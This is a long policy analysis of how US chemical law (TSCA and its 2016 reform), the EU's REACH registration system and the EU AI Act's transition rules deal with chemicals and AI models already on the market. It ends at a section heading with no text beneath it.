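Methylene chloride is a solvent used in paint strippers and degreasers. EPA had identified health risks from the paint strippers in 2014, before the reform. To avoid a slow start, Congress told EPA to start evaluating ten chemicals from the Work Plan immediately. EPA chose methylene chloride as one of the ten in December 2016, so the chemical skipped the ranking step.

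| Step | Time the Act allows | Methylene chloride |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 9 to 12 months | Skipped; selected in December 2016 |
| Risk evaluation | 3 years, or 3.5 with an extension | June 2020, after 3.5 years |
| Proposed rule | 1 year after the evaluation | May 2023, after almost 3 years |
| Final rule | 2 years after the evaluation | May 2024, after almost 4 years |

EPA may extend the deadlines for rules by up to two years in total. A chemical that starts with ranking should have a final rule within six years, or eight and a half if EPA uses every extension. The rule for methylene chloride, which did not go through ranking, took almost seven and a half years. Meanwhile, in 2019, EPA used its earlier work to ban consumer paint removers containing the solvent.

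The 2020 evaluation covered 53 conditions of use. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them and none in the other six. In November 2022, under a new administration, EPA replaced those separate findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. It also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment.

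The final rule of May 2024 banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed 13 under strict controls. For those 13, it set a limit of 2 parts per million in workplace air, averaged over eight hours. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had a limit of 25.

### Results after ten years

Bergeson and Engler count 15 final risk evaluations and five final rules under the new process. Their count of evaluations matches the total as of January 2025. Duvall and colleagues list 23 final evaluations as of the end of June 2026, covering 22 chemicals because EPA evaluated asbestos in two parts. The number of final rules was still five.

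| Position at the end of June 2026 | Evaluations | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Final rule issued | 5 | Methylene chloride, chrysotile asbestos, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene, carbon tetrachloride |
| Rule proposed but not final | 3 | 1-bromopropane, N-methylpyrrolidone, Pigment Violet 29 |
| Rule required but not yet proposed | 14 | Among them formaldehyde, older uses of asbestos and seven phthalates (plastic softeners) |
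| Evaluation published in May 2026 | 1 | 1,2-dichloroethane |

Some of these rules are years overdue. EPA finished evaluating HBCD, a flame retardant, in September 2020 and should have proposed a rule a year later, but had not done so by June 2026. EPA completed its first ten evaluations by January 2021 and no others until September 2024.

Lawsuits have forced some of the recent progress. Community groups sued over missed deadlines and obtained a consent decree (a court-enforced settlement) that required EPA to complete eleven evaluations in 2026, of which it had finished one by the end of June. An asbestos victims' group sued in April 2026 over the missing rule on older uses of asbestos, and two months later EPA promised a proposal by June 2027.

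The Act also created a fast track for certain chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. It required EPA to reduce exposure to them without first evaluating their risks, and EPA issued rules on five of them in January 2021. Including these, Marrapese and colleagues count ten existing chemicals regulated since 2016 and call the amount of evaluation and regulation a record for TSCA. That is fair, since EPA had restricted only five chemicals or groups under the old law by 2013. But all five rules from the main process and one from the fast track were challenged in court.

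### How long the inventory would take

If EPA runs 20 evaluations at a time and each takes three years, it completes 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7, a year. This is the slowest pace the Act allows without extensions. The actual pace was 23 evaluations in ten years, or 2.3 a year. The time needed for any group of chemicals is their number divided by the pace:

| Group of chemicals | Number | At the statutory minimum | At the actual pace |
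|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 Work Plan | 90 | 14 years | 39 years |
| Made or imported above a million pounds a year in 1998 | 2,863 | 430 years | 1,200 years |
| Active inventory | about 41,000 | 6,200 years | 18,000 years |

If EPA completes the other ten evaluations due by December 31, 2026, its average will rise to about 3.1 a year. At that rate, evaluating the active inventory would take about 13,000 years.

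Nobody expects EPA to evaluate every active chemical in full. Many are probably harmless enough to count as low priority, and EPA can study similar ones together, as it did with five phthalates in December 2025. But it has ranked only 20 chemicals as low priority, the number the Act required, and Marrapese and colleagues doubt that it will have time to rank more. For most of the inventory, the legal position is much as it was in 1976. The law's effect depends almost entirely on whether EPA picks the right chemicals to evaluate, and it has to choose with little data on most of the candidates.

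### Slower review of new chemicals

Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical if EPA raised no objection within 90 days. Now EPA must first make a finding on each new chemical, and a lack of information is reason enough to restrict it. A chemical already on the market, however, stays on sale while EPA looks for the missing data.

EPA often exceeds the 90-day limit by months and sometimes by years. On June 1, 2026, it had 571 submissions pending, down from 584 in January. It has completed an average of 142 reviews a year since 2021. By February 2026, it had regulated 1,087 new chemicals since the reform and prohibited 23, and companies had withdrawn 491. According to Marrapese and colleagues, these three groups make up 66% of all notices, which implies roughly 2,400 notices in almost ten years, or about 250 a year. Between 1979 and 2005, companies submitted around 1,200 a year.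 Some of the decline may have come before the reform, so the figures don't show how much slow reviews discouraged companies from filing.

The cause of the delays is in dispute. Marrapese and colleagues, of the law firm Wiley, point to the many technical reports EPA now writes for each chemical and the long consent orders it drafts one at a time. They also want more resources for the agency. House Republicans want EPA to replace outdated models and record why a review runs late. EPA's December 2024 rule instead addressed the poor quality of the information in companies' notices. Duvall and colleagues think the rule may reduce delays, but it is being challenged in court.

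Staffing probably matters too. EPA is late with both old and new chemicals, which suggests a shortage of people, although the same Act added work to both programmes. EPA nevertheless proposed cutting the equivalent of 61 full-time staff from its TSCA work for the 2027 budget year.

The 2016 reform was meant to deal with existing chemicals, but it has probably widened the gap Stavins described between how the law treats old and new ones. Since then, EPA has restricted or turned away most new chemicals and regulated ten of about 41,000 old ones.

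### Judging a chemical as a whole or use by use

EPA has changed its position twice on how to evaluate a chemical with dozens of uses. Its 2017 procedural rule allowed separate findings on each use, which EPA made for the first ten chemicals. A 2024 rule required EPA to cover every use, reach one finding for the whole chemical and assume no protective equipment. In September 2025, under the second Trump administration, EPA proposed to reverse all three requirements, arguing that it could meet its deadlines only by concentrating on the uses with the greatest potential for risk. Duvall and colleagues report that the new rule was still not final at the end of June 2026.

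Industry groups mostly support the proposal. They object to whole-chemical findings because EPA can condemn a harmless use along with the dangerous ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *East Fork Enterprises Inc. v. EPA* (2024) adds that EPA was in effect demanding the removal of all risk, when the Act covers only unreasonable risk.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), environmental groups called the proposal "legally baseless" and said it would understate people's exposure. For example, if someone is exposed to the same solvent at work, at home and in the air, each exposure may look acceptable alone while the total does not. The attorneys general of 15 states made a similar objection, as did some activists in the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, which is usually friendly to the administration.

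Trade unions focused on protective equipment. They argued that EPA should determine how dangerous the exposure is before deciding whether masks and gloves are enough protection. If EPA assumes from the start that workers wear the equipment, it may find no unreasonable risk and write no rule for that use. TSCA would then not require any employer to provide the equipment the finding depended on. Industry replies that many workplaces already use such equipment and that ignoring it exaggerates the risk. Both objections are sound, and EPA could meet them by estimating exposure with and without equipment and requiring the equipment wherever its finding relies on it.

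### East Fork v. EPA

These questions reached the Fifth Circuit, which had issued the 1991 asbestos ruling, in a challenge to the methylene chloride rule. East Fork Enterprises, the American Chemistry Council and a paint company wanted the court to overturn the rule, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a stricter one. EPA defended the rule in December 2024. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the agency told the court it would no longer defend the whole-chemical finding or its treatment of protective equipment, both of which it was reconsidering.

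On September 15, 2026 the court unanimously vacated both the rule and the risk finding behind it, rejected the Sierra Club's petition and sent the matter back to EPA. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, describes three main holdings:

- EPA must find an unreasonable risk in each condition of use that it regulates. A single finding for the whole chemical is not enough.
- The words "to the extent necessary" limit what EPA may do. It had moved too close to blanket bans and near-zero risk without showing that each use required them.
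- EPA lacked substantial evidence for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment. The assumption also conflicted with past practice and OSHA's standards.

Bergeson (2026) reports in *The East Fork Decision* that the judges also found EPA's risk assessment arbitrary and inconsistent with the Act's requirement to use the best available science. EPA may not play down information in its record without a strong justification.

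The ruling brings back part of the problem that Congress tried to solve in 2016. Congress removed the words "least burdensome" but kept the requirement of substantial evidence, and the court now expects EPA to justify the severity of its controls for each use. EPA does not have to work out the costs of every milder option, as it had to in 1991, but justifying controls for 53 uses is still a heavy burden.

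It is less clear how much the disputed policies affected the outcome for methylene chloride. In 2020 EPA judged each use separately and assumed some protective equipment, and it still found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses. EPA could try to rebuild much of the rule on that basis. But the court's criticism of the risk assessment may also apply to the earlier work, and EPA's present leadership has shown little interest in restoring the full rule.

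The decision also strengthens the industry's case against the 2024 ban on chrysotile asbestos, the only type of asbestos still imported. That rule ends most uses within two years but allows some to continue longer, one until 2037, under a workplace exposure limit. The companies argue that if the limit protects workers during the phase-out, the ban goes further than necessary. By this reasoning, a regulator weakens its case for ending a use by granting a generous transition. The Fifth Circuit heard the asbestos case in June 2026. The other three rules are also under challenge, and EPA has said it plans to amend or reconsider all of them.

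Courts have also sent rules back for being too weak. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled on decaBDE, a flame retardant on the fast track. EPA had chosen not to regulate it in wastewater, sewage sludge, discarded products and recycled goods, and the judges found no substantial evidence for that choice. *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (Gould, 2026) ordered EPA to reconsider but left the existing restrictions in force, a partial victory for health advocates. By contrast, none of the limits in the methylene chloride rule stayed in place after that rule was vacated.

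### Congress in 2026

EPA's authority to charge fees was due to end on September 30, 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to reopen the law. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft bill in January. It would let EPA consider a hazard or exposure only if it would "more likely than not" create an unreasonable risk. Latham & Watkins read this as excluding anything with less than a 50% chance of creating such a risk, which could speed up evaluations by narrowing them. Manufacturers would also again benefit more from missing data, since EPA would need stronger evidence before it could consider a hazard. The draft would let EPA add up a person's exposures from different sources only after explaining in writing why this was necessary.

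A Senate draft followed in February and dealt mainly with new chemicals. It proposed four tiers of review, accredited outside assessors, and a route to market for companies that accept an enforceable safety plan. It would also narrow the conditions of use that EPA must consider, excluding hypothetical uses, misuse, and uses that break other laws.

Democrats were unenthusiastic about both drafts. In April Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced a separate bill that would add to EPA's duties during evaluations and expand judicial review, but would not renew the fees. Another bill, introduced in 2025, would ban commercial asbestos by statute, so EPA would not have to defend its own ban.

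Congress then put off the larger changes as the midterm elections approached. A temporary spending law signed on September 2 extended the fee authority only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). In November, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees, because they raise revenue, but would probably not change the rest of the law. The Republican drafts have little chance in the next Congress, and a Democratic bill to strengthen the Act would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

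## Europe's REACH: registration of old chemicals by deadline

Europe began with much the same problem as the United States. The European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances (EINECS) listed more than 100,000 substances that were on the market by September 1981. Companies had to notify the authorities and supply test data before selling most newer substances, but they could go on selling the listed ones. In 1993 the EU made public authorities responsible for assessing the listed substances. Over more than a decade, they selected 141, about one in 700, for full assessment and completed only some of the assessments.

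The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), replaced the earlier rules. It required companies to gather data on their own substances, old and new, and submit it to a new European Chemicals Agency by fixed dates. Under TSCA, by contrast, EPA had needed grounds to demand data on each old chemical.

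### No data, no market

A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the agency. Without a registration, it may not make the substance in the EU or put it on the market there, a rule usually called "no data, no market". Sachs (2009) notes in *Jumping the Pond* that the European chemicals market was then the largest in the world, with sales of €537 billion in 2007, so losing access to it was a serious threat. TSCA had often rewarded ignorance, but Sachs argued that REACH "rewards knowledge, rather than ignorance".

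The registration rule has exceptions. Polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, don't need registration, although some of their ingredients do. A company developing a product or process can get a five-year exemption. Substances that companies had already notified under the old rules for new chemicals counted as registered, and their makers had to supply more data only when production reached the next threshold. The transition was easiest for these newer substances because companies had already supplied data on them.

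If the registration rule had applied to all chemicals at once, companies would have had to stop selling most old ones until they had registered them. The European Parliament and Council spread registration over several years to avoid overloading companies or authorities, but wanted no "undue delay".

### Pre-registration and shared studies

The first step was pre-registration, which ran from June 1 to December 1, 2008. A company gave the agency the substance's name and identity numbers, a contact person, the quantity band and the deadline it expected to meet. It paid no fee and supplied no test results. A company that missed this step lost the extra time and needed a full registration to keep the substance on the market. Companies that started making or importing an old substance later could still pre-register if they did so within six months of reaching one tonne a year and at least a year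 before the relevant deadline.

The agency had to publish the list of pre-registered substances by January 1, 2009. A paint maker could check the list for its ingredients and, if one was missing, ask the agency to pass the paint maker's details to any company thinking of registering that ingredient. Customers of small-volume suppliers had more than nine years' warning that an ingredient might become unavailable.

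Companies that had pre-registered the same substance then joined a Substance Information Exchange Forum, where they shared studies:

1. Before running a test, a member had to ask whether another member already had the result. If the test involved vertebrate animals, it had to request the existing study.
2. The owner had a month to prove what the study had cost. If the members couldn't agree on a fair split, they shared the cost equally.
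3. If nobody had the result, one member ran the test for everyone who needed it. The agency chose that member if they could not agree.
4. A lead company submitted the shared data. Each of the others submitted its own identity, quantities and uses.

A company could submit data separately if a joint submission would cost it too much or reveal trade secrets, or if it disagreed with the lead company's choice of data. It had to explain its reasons to the agency. Once a study had been on file for 12 years, other companies could use it to register without paying for it.

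Competitors had a reason to withhold studies from each other, so REACH discouraged it. A company that refused to share its animal study could not register until it did. The other companies could register without the result if they explained the gap in their dossier, the package of data they submitted. This is an early example of a stated gap, and REACH penalized the company that had caused it. If the study's owner still refused after a year, the agency could order a repeat of the test.

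### Deadlines and data by tonnage

The deadline and the amount of data both depended on how much of the substance each company made or imported in a year:

| Quantity per company per year | Deadline for old substances | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tonnes | June 1, 2018 | Physical and chemical properties, plus basic toxicity data for substances that meet criteria for concern |
| 10 to 100 tonnes | June 1, 2018 | Basic and intermediate toxicity data, and a chemical safety report |
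| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | June 1, 2013 | The same, plus proposals for longer-term tests |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | December 1, 2010 | The same, plus proposals for the most extensive tests |

Two kinds of hazardous substance had to meet the 2010 deadline at lower volumes. The threshold was one tonne for substances in the top two categories for causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and 100 tonnes for those very toxic to aquatic life with possible long-term effects. These rules relied on existing classifications, so a dangerous substance that nobody had tested could wait until 2018.

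The legislators used volume as a rough indicator of how much people and the environment might be exposed to a substance. A company can look up its own production figures, whereas EPA had to estimate exposure before it could order a test. But REACH counts volume separately for each company. If 20 companies each make 50 tonnes of a substance, none of them has to propose the long-term tests that a single company making all 1,000 tonnes would.

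REACH also kept some grandfathering in its lowest band, for substances made at one to ten tonnes a year. Companies must always provide basic toxicity data for a new substance in this band, but for an old one only if it meets the criteria for concern. This difference remained after the 2018 deadline. Companies must still submit any relevant data they already have.

At 100 tonnes and above, a company can register with a proposal for the longer tests rather than the results. Before testing begins, the agency decides whether each test is necessary. Outsiders have 45 days to submit existing studies that might make an animal test unnecessary. A substance can therefore have a complete registration years before anyone knows its long-term effects.

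Companies may also fill gaps without new tests by using computer models or data from similar substances, and they can sometimes omit a test by showing that exposure is low enough. They must justify these choices, so the value of a dossier depends heavily on how carefully someone reads the justifications.

### A substance made at 50 tonnes a year

Suppose a company makes 50 tonnes a year of a dye ingredient listed in EINECS. It had to pre-register by December 1, 2008 and then join the forum for that ingredient. Its normal registration deadline was June 1, 2018. If the ingredient was already classified as a carcinogen in the top two categories, the deadline was December 1, 2010. If it was classified as very toxic to aquatic life, the deadline stayed the same, because the earlier date for those substances applied only from 100 tonnes a year. But if production reached 100 tonnes in a year after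 June 1, 2007, the company could face the 2013 deadline.

A dossier for 50 tonnes must include data from two annexes of the regulation. The first covers basic properties and includes an Ames-type mutation test, which most American new-chemical notices lacked. The second adds studies such as a 28-day toxicity test. The company does not have to propose the longer tests required at 100 tonnes or more.

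Because the company makes more than ten tonnes of the substance, it also needs a chemical safety report. In the report, the company assesses hazards to health and the environment, physical dangers such as fire, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. If the substance is hazardous, or does persist and build up, the company must also estimate exposure for each identified use and describe how to control that exposure.

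Until a year before the deadline, a customer could ask the company to cover a particular use, such as dyeing leather, in its report. If the company thought the use was unsafe, it had to give the customer and the agency written reasons. A customer that used the ingredient in ways the report did not cover usually had to write its own report.

The agency had three weeks to check whether a dossier was complete. If the company submitted it in the last two months before the deadline, the agency had until three months after the deadline. It told the company about any missing items and set a date for supplying them. If the company missed that date, the agency rejected the registration and kept the fee. If the agency raised no objection in time, production could continue.

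Registration also brings continuing duties. The company must update its dossier when it learns of new risks or its production moves into a different tonnage band. If production reaches 100 tonnes a year, the company must tell the agency what further information it needs. It must keep its records for at least ten years after it last makes or supplies the substance, and if it closes down, whoever liquidates or takes over the business inherits that duty.

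Under the normal deadline, the company could sell its dye ingredient for 11 years after REACH came into force in 2007 without submitting any toxicity data. The transition was long, but the company and its customers knew from the start when it would end.

### Who has to prove what

To register a substance, a company must supply data on it and assess its risks. The company does not have to convince the agency that the substance is safe before selling it, and a registration number does not mean the agency has approved the substance.

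REACH places a much heavier burden on the use of substances of very high concern, among them carcinogens and chemicals that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things. Authorities identify these substances and put them on a candidate list, from which the EU selects some for authorisation. After a set date, companies may use a selected substance only with permission from the European Commission, unless that use is exempt. The applicant must show that it adequately controls the risks or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. Every application must analyse the alternatives, and every permission comes up for review after a set period.

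This is close to what Sachs later wanted for American law. The process requires a lot of work from officials too, so the European Parliament and Council decided to put only a limited number of substances through it at a time.

Authorities can also restrict any substance, registered or not, but they must show that the risk is unacceptable and needs action across the EU. A member state, or the agency at the Commission's request, makes this case in a dossier. The agency's committees examine the risks and the economic effects, and the Commission then decides with representatives of the member states. Companies can submit evidence against the restriction, but they do not have to prove that their product is safe.

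Scholars have disagreed about how far REACH departs from TSCA. Sachs saw a clear break, because REACH requires companies to supply data before they can sell a chemical and shifts the burden of proof to them for the most hazardous substances. Sachs also cites the legal scholar John Applegate, who thought that REACH follows many of TSCA's basic approaches. Applegate's view fits restrictions well, since both European and US officials have to establish the risk. But European officials usually start with a dossier that companies have paid for, while EPA often started with almost no data.

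### What companies submitted

Companies had filed about 2.7 million pre-registrations for more than 140,000 substances by the end of 2008, and had registered a little over 21,000 substances by the final deadline in 2018. Pre-registration was free and not binding, so companies filed entries as a precaution, some for substances they never made in quantities above a tonne. The difference is therefore not a measure of how many chemicals REACH removed from the market.

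Companies have registered more than 21,000 substances under REACH, far more than the 141 that authorities had once selected for assessment. But registration requires less than those assessments did, and many of the dossiers were poor.

The regulation itself is part of the cause. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the agency's completeness check "shall not include an assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data. In practice, software could do most of the checking. A company running out of time could fill every required field with weak studies or poor justifications for missing ones, get its registration number and keep selling the chemical.

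The agency looks at quality later, in compliance checks on a share of the dossiers. It found that most of those it checked lacked required safety information. It often chose dossiers because it suspected gaps, so the average dossier was probably better than these results suggest. But the problem was plainly common, and the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, still lists dossier compliance among the gaps that a reform was supposed to close.

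In response, the agency's staff began in 2016 to check by hand some parts of new dossiers that the software could not judge, such as the reasons given for leaving out a test. When a compliance check reveals a gap, the agency can order the company to fill it by a set date. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers that the agency must check in each tonnage band from 5% to 20%.

These measures improve the data slowly. A company normally keeps its registration while it runs the missing test, so it can submit a poor dossier and still sell the chemical for several more years. The "no data, no market" sanction works best against a company that submits nothing.

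Reading dossiers closely before accepting them might have recreated the old bottleneck. Officials could not have reviewed thousands of dossiers in the weeks around each deadline, and delaying every decision would have held up companies that had done the work properly. Even a bad dossier identifies a responsible company and gives officials something to check. These are good reasons not to judge all the science before accepting a dossier, but they don't explain why the agency did not start reading companies' excuses for missing data until 2016. It could have read a sample of them from the first deadline onwards.

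Some companies submit nothing. The Council of the European Union reports that inspectors carried out 2,603 inspections in 29 European countries and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. They also found that 16% of the restricted substances they checked did not comply with the rules. These figures come from a targeted enforcement project, so they do not describe the whole market, but they suggest that the market sanction is weak at the border, where online shops send parcels straight to consumers and inspectors can open only a few of them. European producers that paid for tests may therefore have to compete with importers that did not.

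### The cost to small companies

Critics argued that REACH would be hardest on small companies because they have fewer sales to spread the cost of a study across. Legislators responded with the one-tonne threshold, lighter requirements at low volumes, national helpdesks and shared studies. The last deadline also applied mostly to small-volume producers, giving them the longest time to prepare.

Sharing a study lowers each company's cost, but the default rule splits the bill equally regardless of how much each company makes, so smaller producers pay more per tonne. Suppose three companies need the same €60,000 study and can't agree on how to divide the bill, so each pays €20,000. Spread over one year's output, that is €20 a tonne for a company making 1,000 tonnes a year, €400 for one making 50, and €2,000 for one making 10.

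No company has to pay for data that its own tonnage band does not require, so the two smaller companies would not share the cost of the long-term tests. The companies can also agree to divide the bill by volume. But a large producer that benefits from an equal split has little reason to agree, and some small producers will find it cheaper to drop a substance. Sachs expected the overall cost to be reasonable, which may be true for the industry as a whole even if the cost is too high for some small producers.

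### Animal testing

The demand for data also led to far more animal testing than the EU had expected. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025) reports that the European Commission first estimated that complying with REACH would require 2.6 million animals, and that the number has already doubled. It is likely to rise further because a 2022 amendment requires extra animal tests for some substances, including some with positive results in laboratory cultures, and the agency may order new tests when it finds a gap in an existing dossier.

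REACH allows animal tests only as a last resort, and its rules on sharing studies exist partly to prevent duplicate tests. But Stoykova argues that in practice officials still treat animal tests as the standard for judging other methods, which they are reluctant to accept. In 2021 the European Parliament called for an action plan to speed up the move away from animal tests, and the Commission later promised a roadmap for phasing them out in chemical safety assessments.

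The scientific objection is that the results may not be worth their cost. Stoykova cites an analysis of 2,366 drugs in which animal tests predicted toxicity in humans barely better than chance. A drug's safety in animals gave almost no assurance that it would be safe in people. Six of the most common animal tests for chemicals have also given different results when researchers repeated them. Evidence on drugs may not fully apply to solvents or dyes, and regulators have reason to be careful about a new method that could miss a hazard in thousands of substances. But a law that prescribes particular tests can keep companies paying for them after better ones exist.

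This objection conflicts with the complaint about poor dossiers, because under the present rules every gap that the agency insists on filling may mean another animal study. The conflict will ease only as officials accept other kinds of evidence, which would also make the remaining gaps cheaper to fill.

### The abandoned revision

In October 2020 the Commission announced a revision of REACH. According to the Council of the European Union, it was meant to improve dossiers, better identify the most dangerous substances, simplify authorisation and restriction, and tighten import controls. The Commission postponed the proposal several times. It produced a first version in September 2025, but its internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected it on September 26, as National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports.

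The Commission kept the plan for a few more months. Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation* quotes the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, telling ministers that October that there was no timeline. In a letter of November 13, 2025 to the Dutch parliament, the European Commission (2025) still said it intended to propose a targeted revision. On April 27, 2026, Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose one, because reopening REACH would be wrong when companies needed legal certainty.

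The chemical industry had been complaining of high energy costs and foreign competition, and its main associations welcomed the decision. Civil society groups opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, and 14 with civil society. By that count industry had better access, but the meetings may not have changed the outcome, since the regulatory board had already rejected the draft and the industry's economic troubles were real.

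The Commission can still change technical parts of REACH through comitology, a procedure for amending the details of a law with committees of national officials, without a full legislative process. It has said it will use comitology to simplify the rules and keep them up to date with the science, and has promised stronger enforcement against imports. Ministers were due to discuss the options on June 25, 2026.

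Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, concluded that major reforms such as registering polymers appeared to have been dropped. A smaller reform, the "mixture assessment factor", might still go ahead. REACH mostly assesses substances one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once, and the factor would make some allowance for the combined risk. By September 2026 the Commission had not said which technical changes it would pursue.

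In November 2026, EU ministers approved a package that simplifies rules for chemical labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers. It also delays new labelling requirements from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The package changed three laws but not REACH, so REACH's registration system remains in force without the planned overhaul.

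## The EU AI Act's rules for models released before August 2025

The EU's AI Act has required providers to document new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. A provider is whoever puts a model on the market under its own name. For models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025, Article 111 gives providers until August 2, 2027 to comply. REACH also set deadlines for old chemicals, but it staggered them by volume, while the AI Act sets one date for all old models.

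Many of the Act's other rules apply to AI systems, the products that companies build around models. Article 111 treats old systems differently from old models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the rules for systems but did not change the deadline for models. It came into force three days after its publication on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

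| What is on the market | Counts as old if released before | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | By August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | Only after a significant design change |
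| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | By August 2, 2030 at the latest |
| Generative systems, which must mark their output | August 2, 2026 | By December 2, 2026 |

High-risk systems get the most generous treatment. The Act will require their providers to document, among other things, where the training data came from. But under the new text of Article 111, this requirement applies to older systems only if they are "subject to significant changes" in design from a set date onward. Like the Clean Air Act's trigger for coal boilers, this rule gives providers a reason not to improve old systems.

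The amendment also enlarged this exemption. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. This also postponed the exemption's cut-off, so a hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027, more than three years after the Act came into force, will count as old. According to the amendment's preamble, if one unit is sold before the cut-off, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A listing on the TSCA inventory had much the same effect, since it covered all future production of a chemical.

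Providers of generative systems, which produce text, images, audio or video, had the shortest transition, with four months to start marking output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. The schedule is demanding but feasible, because a provider can add marking to a finished system without knowing its history. The requirement to summarize training data is harder to apply to old models because the provider needs information about how they were trained.

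### Which models count as old

Whether a model predates the cut-off depends on when the provider first supplied it in the EU, either for payment or free. Guidelines for providers from the European Commission (2025) list examples of ways to supply a model, including a download, a chatbot, a mobile app and a programming interface. The dates when the developer collected the data or finished the training don't matter. California also goes by release date, but its law covers releases back to 2022.

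The age of the training data therefore doesn't affect which rules apply under the Act. If a developer trains a model in 2026 on web pages collected in 2019, the model counts as new, and its provider must publish a summary of the training data on release. The Commission makes allowance for missing records only for models released before August 2025, so this provider can't use it, while one that released a model trained on the same pages in 2024 can. That gives developers a reason to stop using undocumented corpora.

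The guidelines are more lenient about further training. They count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the stage that builds its general abilities. Anything the same provider does to the model after that counts as part of the same model, so the 2027 deadline still applies. On this reading, a company could train its 2024 model on fresh data in 2026 and publish nothing about that data until August 2027.

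Claude Opus 4.1 is a possible example. Anthropic released it on August 5, 2025, three days after the cut-off, as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4 from that May. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, lists Opus 4.1 among the models that lack a required summary. But if it came from the same pre-training run as Opus 4, which outsiders can't check, the guidelines suggest that Anthropic has until 2027 to publish one.

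### What the summary asks for

Providers must publish a summary of their training content even if they give the model away under an open-source licence. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, and some of its entries are much harder than others to complete for an old model.

| Entry | What the provider must give | Difficulty years later |
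|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges for each type of data | Low; a rough estimate is enough |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether there was any, and of what type | Low; contracts usually survive |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest | Medium; names survive better than sizes |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services | Medium; staff must know which files went into training |
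| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it | High if the team mixed it with other text |
| Opt-outs and illegal content | What the provider did to respect the first and remove the second | High; depends on old settings and filters |
| The provider's own web crawl | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, and the top 10% of domains | Highest; needs the address of every page |

The ranges for the amount of data are wide. The text ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one corpus in the middle range can be ten thousand times the size of another. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. A provider that has lost its files can usually choose the right range using the training budget or an old presentation.

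A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training. If a model's public text datasets came to 2 trillion tokens after filtering, the provider would have to name each one with more than 60 billion. At most 33 datasets of any one type can exceed this threshold. A collection of novels with a billion tokens would fall far below it, so the provider could include the collection in a general description without naming it, even though novelists may care more about it than about anything else in the corpus.

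To apply the threshold to an old model, the provider needs the size of each dataset after filtering. A provider that has deleted the filtered files can download the original dataset again, if it is still online, and estimate the filtered size from it. The template also accepts "not known" for the collection dates of a public dataset that someone else collected.

The provider must list the top 10% of the internet domains it crawled, or paid someone to crawl, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a crawl of 4 million domains, a large company would list 400,000 and a small one 1,000. The list is simple to compute if the team stored each page's address with its text, but impossible if it kept only the cleaned text.

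The rule does not apply to ready-made web collections. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its pages from there names only the archive, not the individual websites. This makes many old models easier to document, but a newspaper has to find out for itself whether the archive contained its articles.

In the template, providers also describe how their crawler treated paywalls and robots.txt, a file in which site owners list what crawlers should not access. For an old model, the answer depends on crawler settings that an engineer may have changed many times and on robots.txt files that site owners have since rewritten.

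For user data, the provider only has to answer two yes-or-no questions, state the type of data, and describe in general terms the services it came from. Synthetic data requires more detail. The provider must name each general-purpose model on the market whose outputs it trained on, and link to that model's summary if there is one. For other models that generated training data, such as its own unreleased ones, it must give some information and may have to describe what those models were trained on, if known. Generated text carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it, and once a team has mixed it with human writing, the team can separate the two only by using a record made at the time.

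### The stated-gap clause

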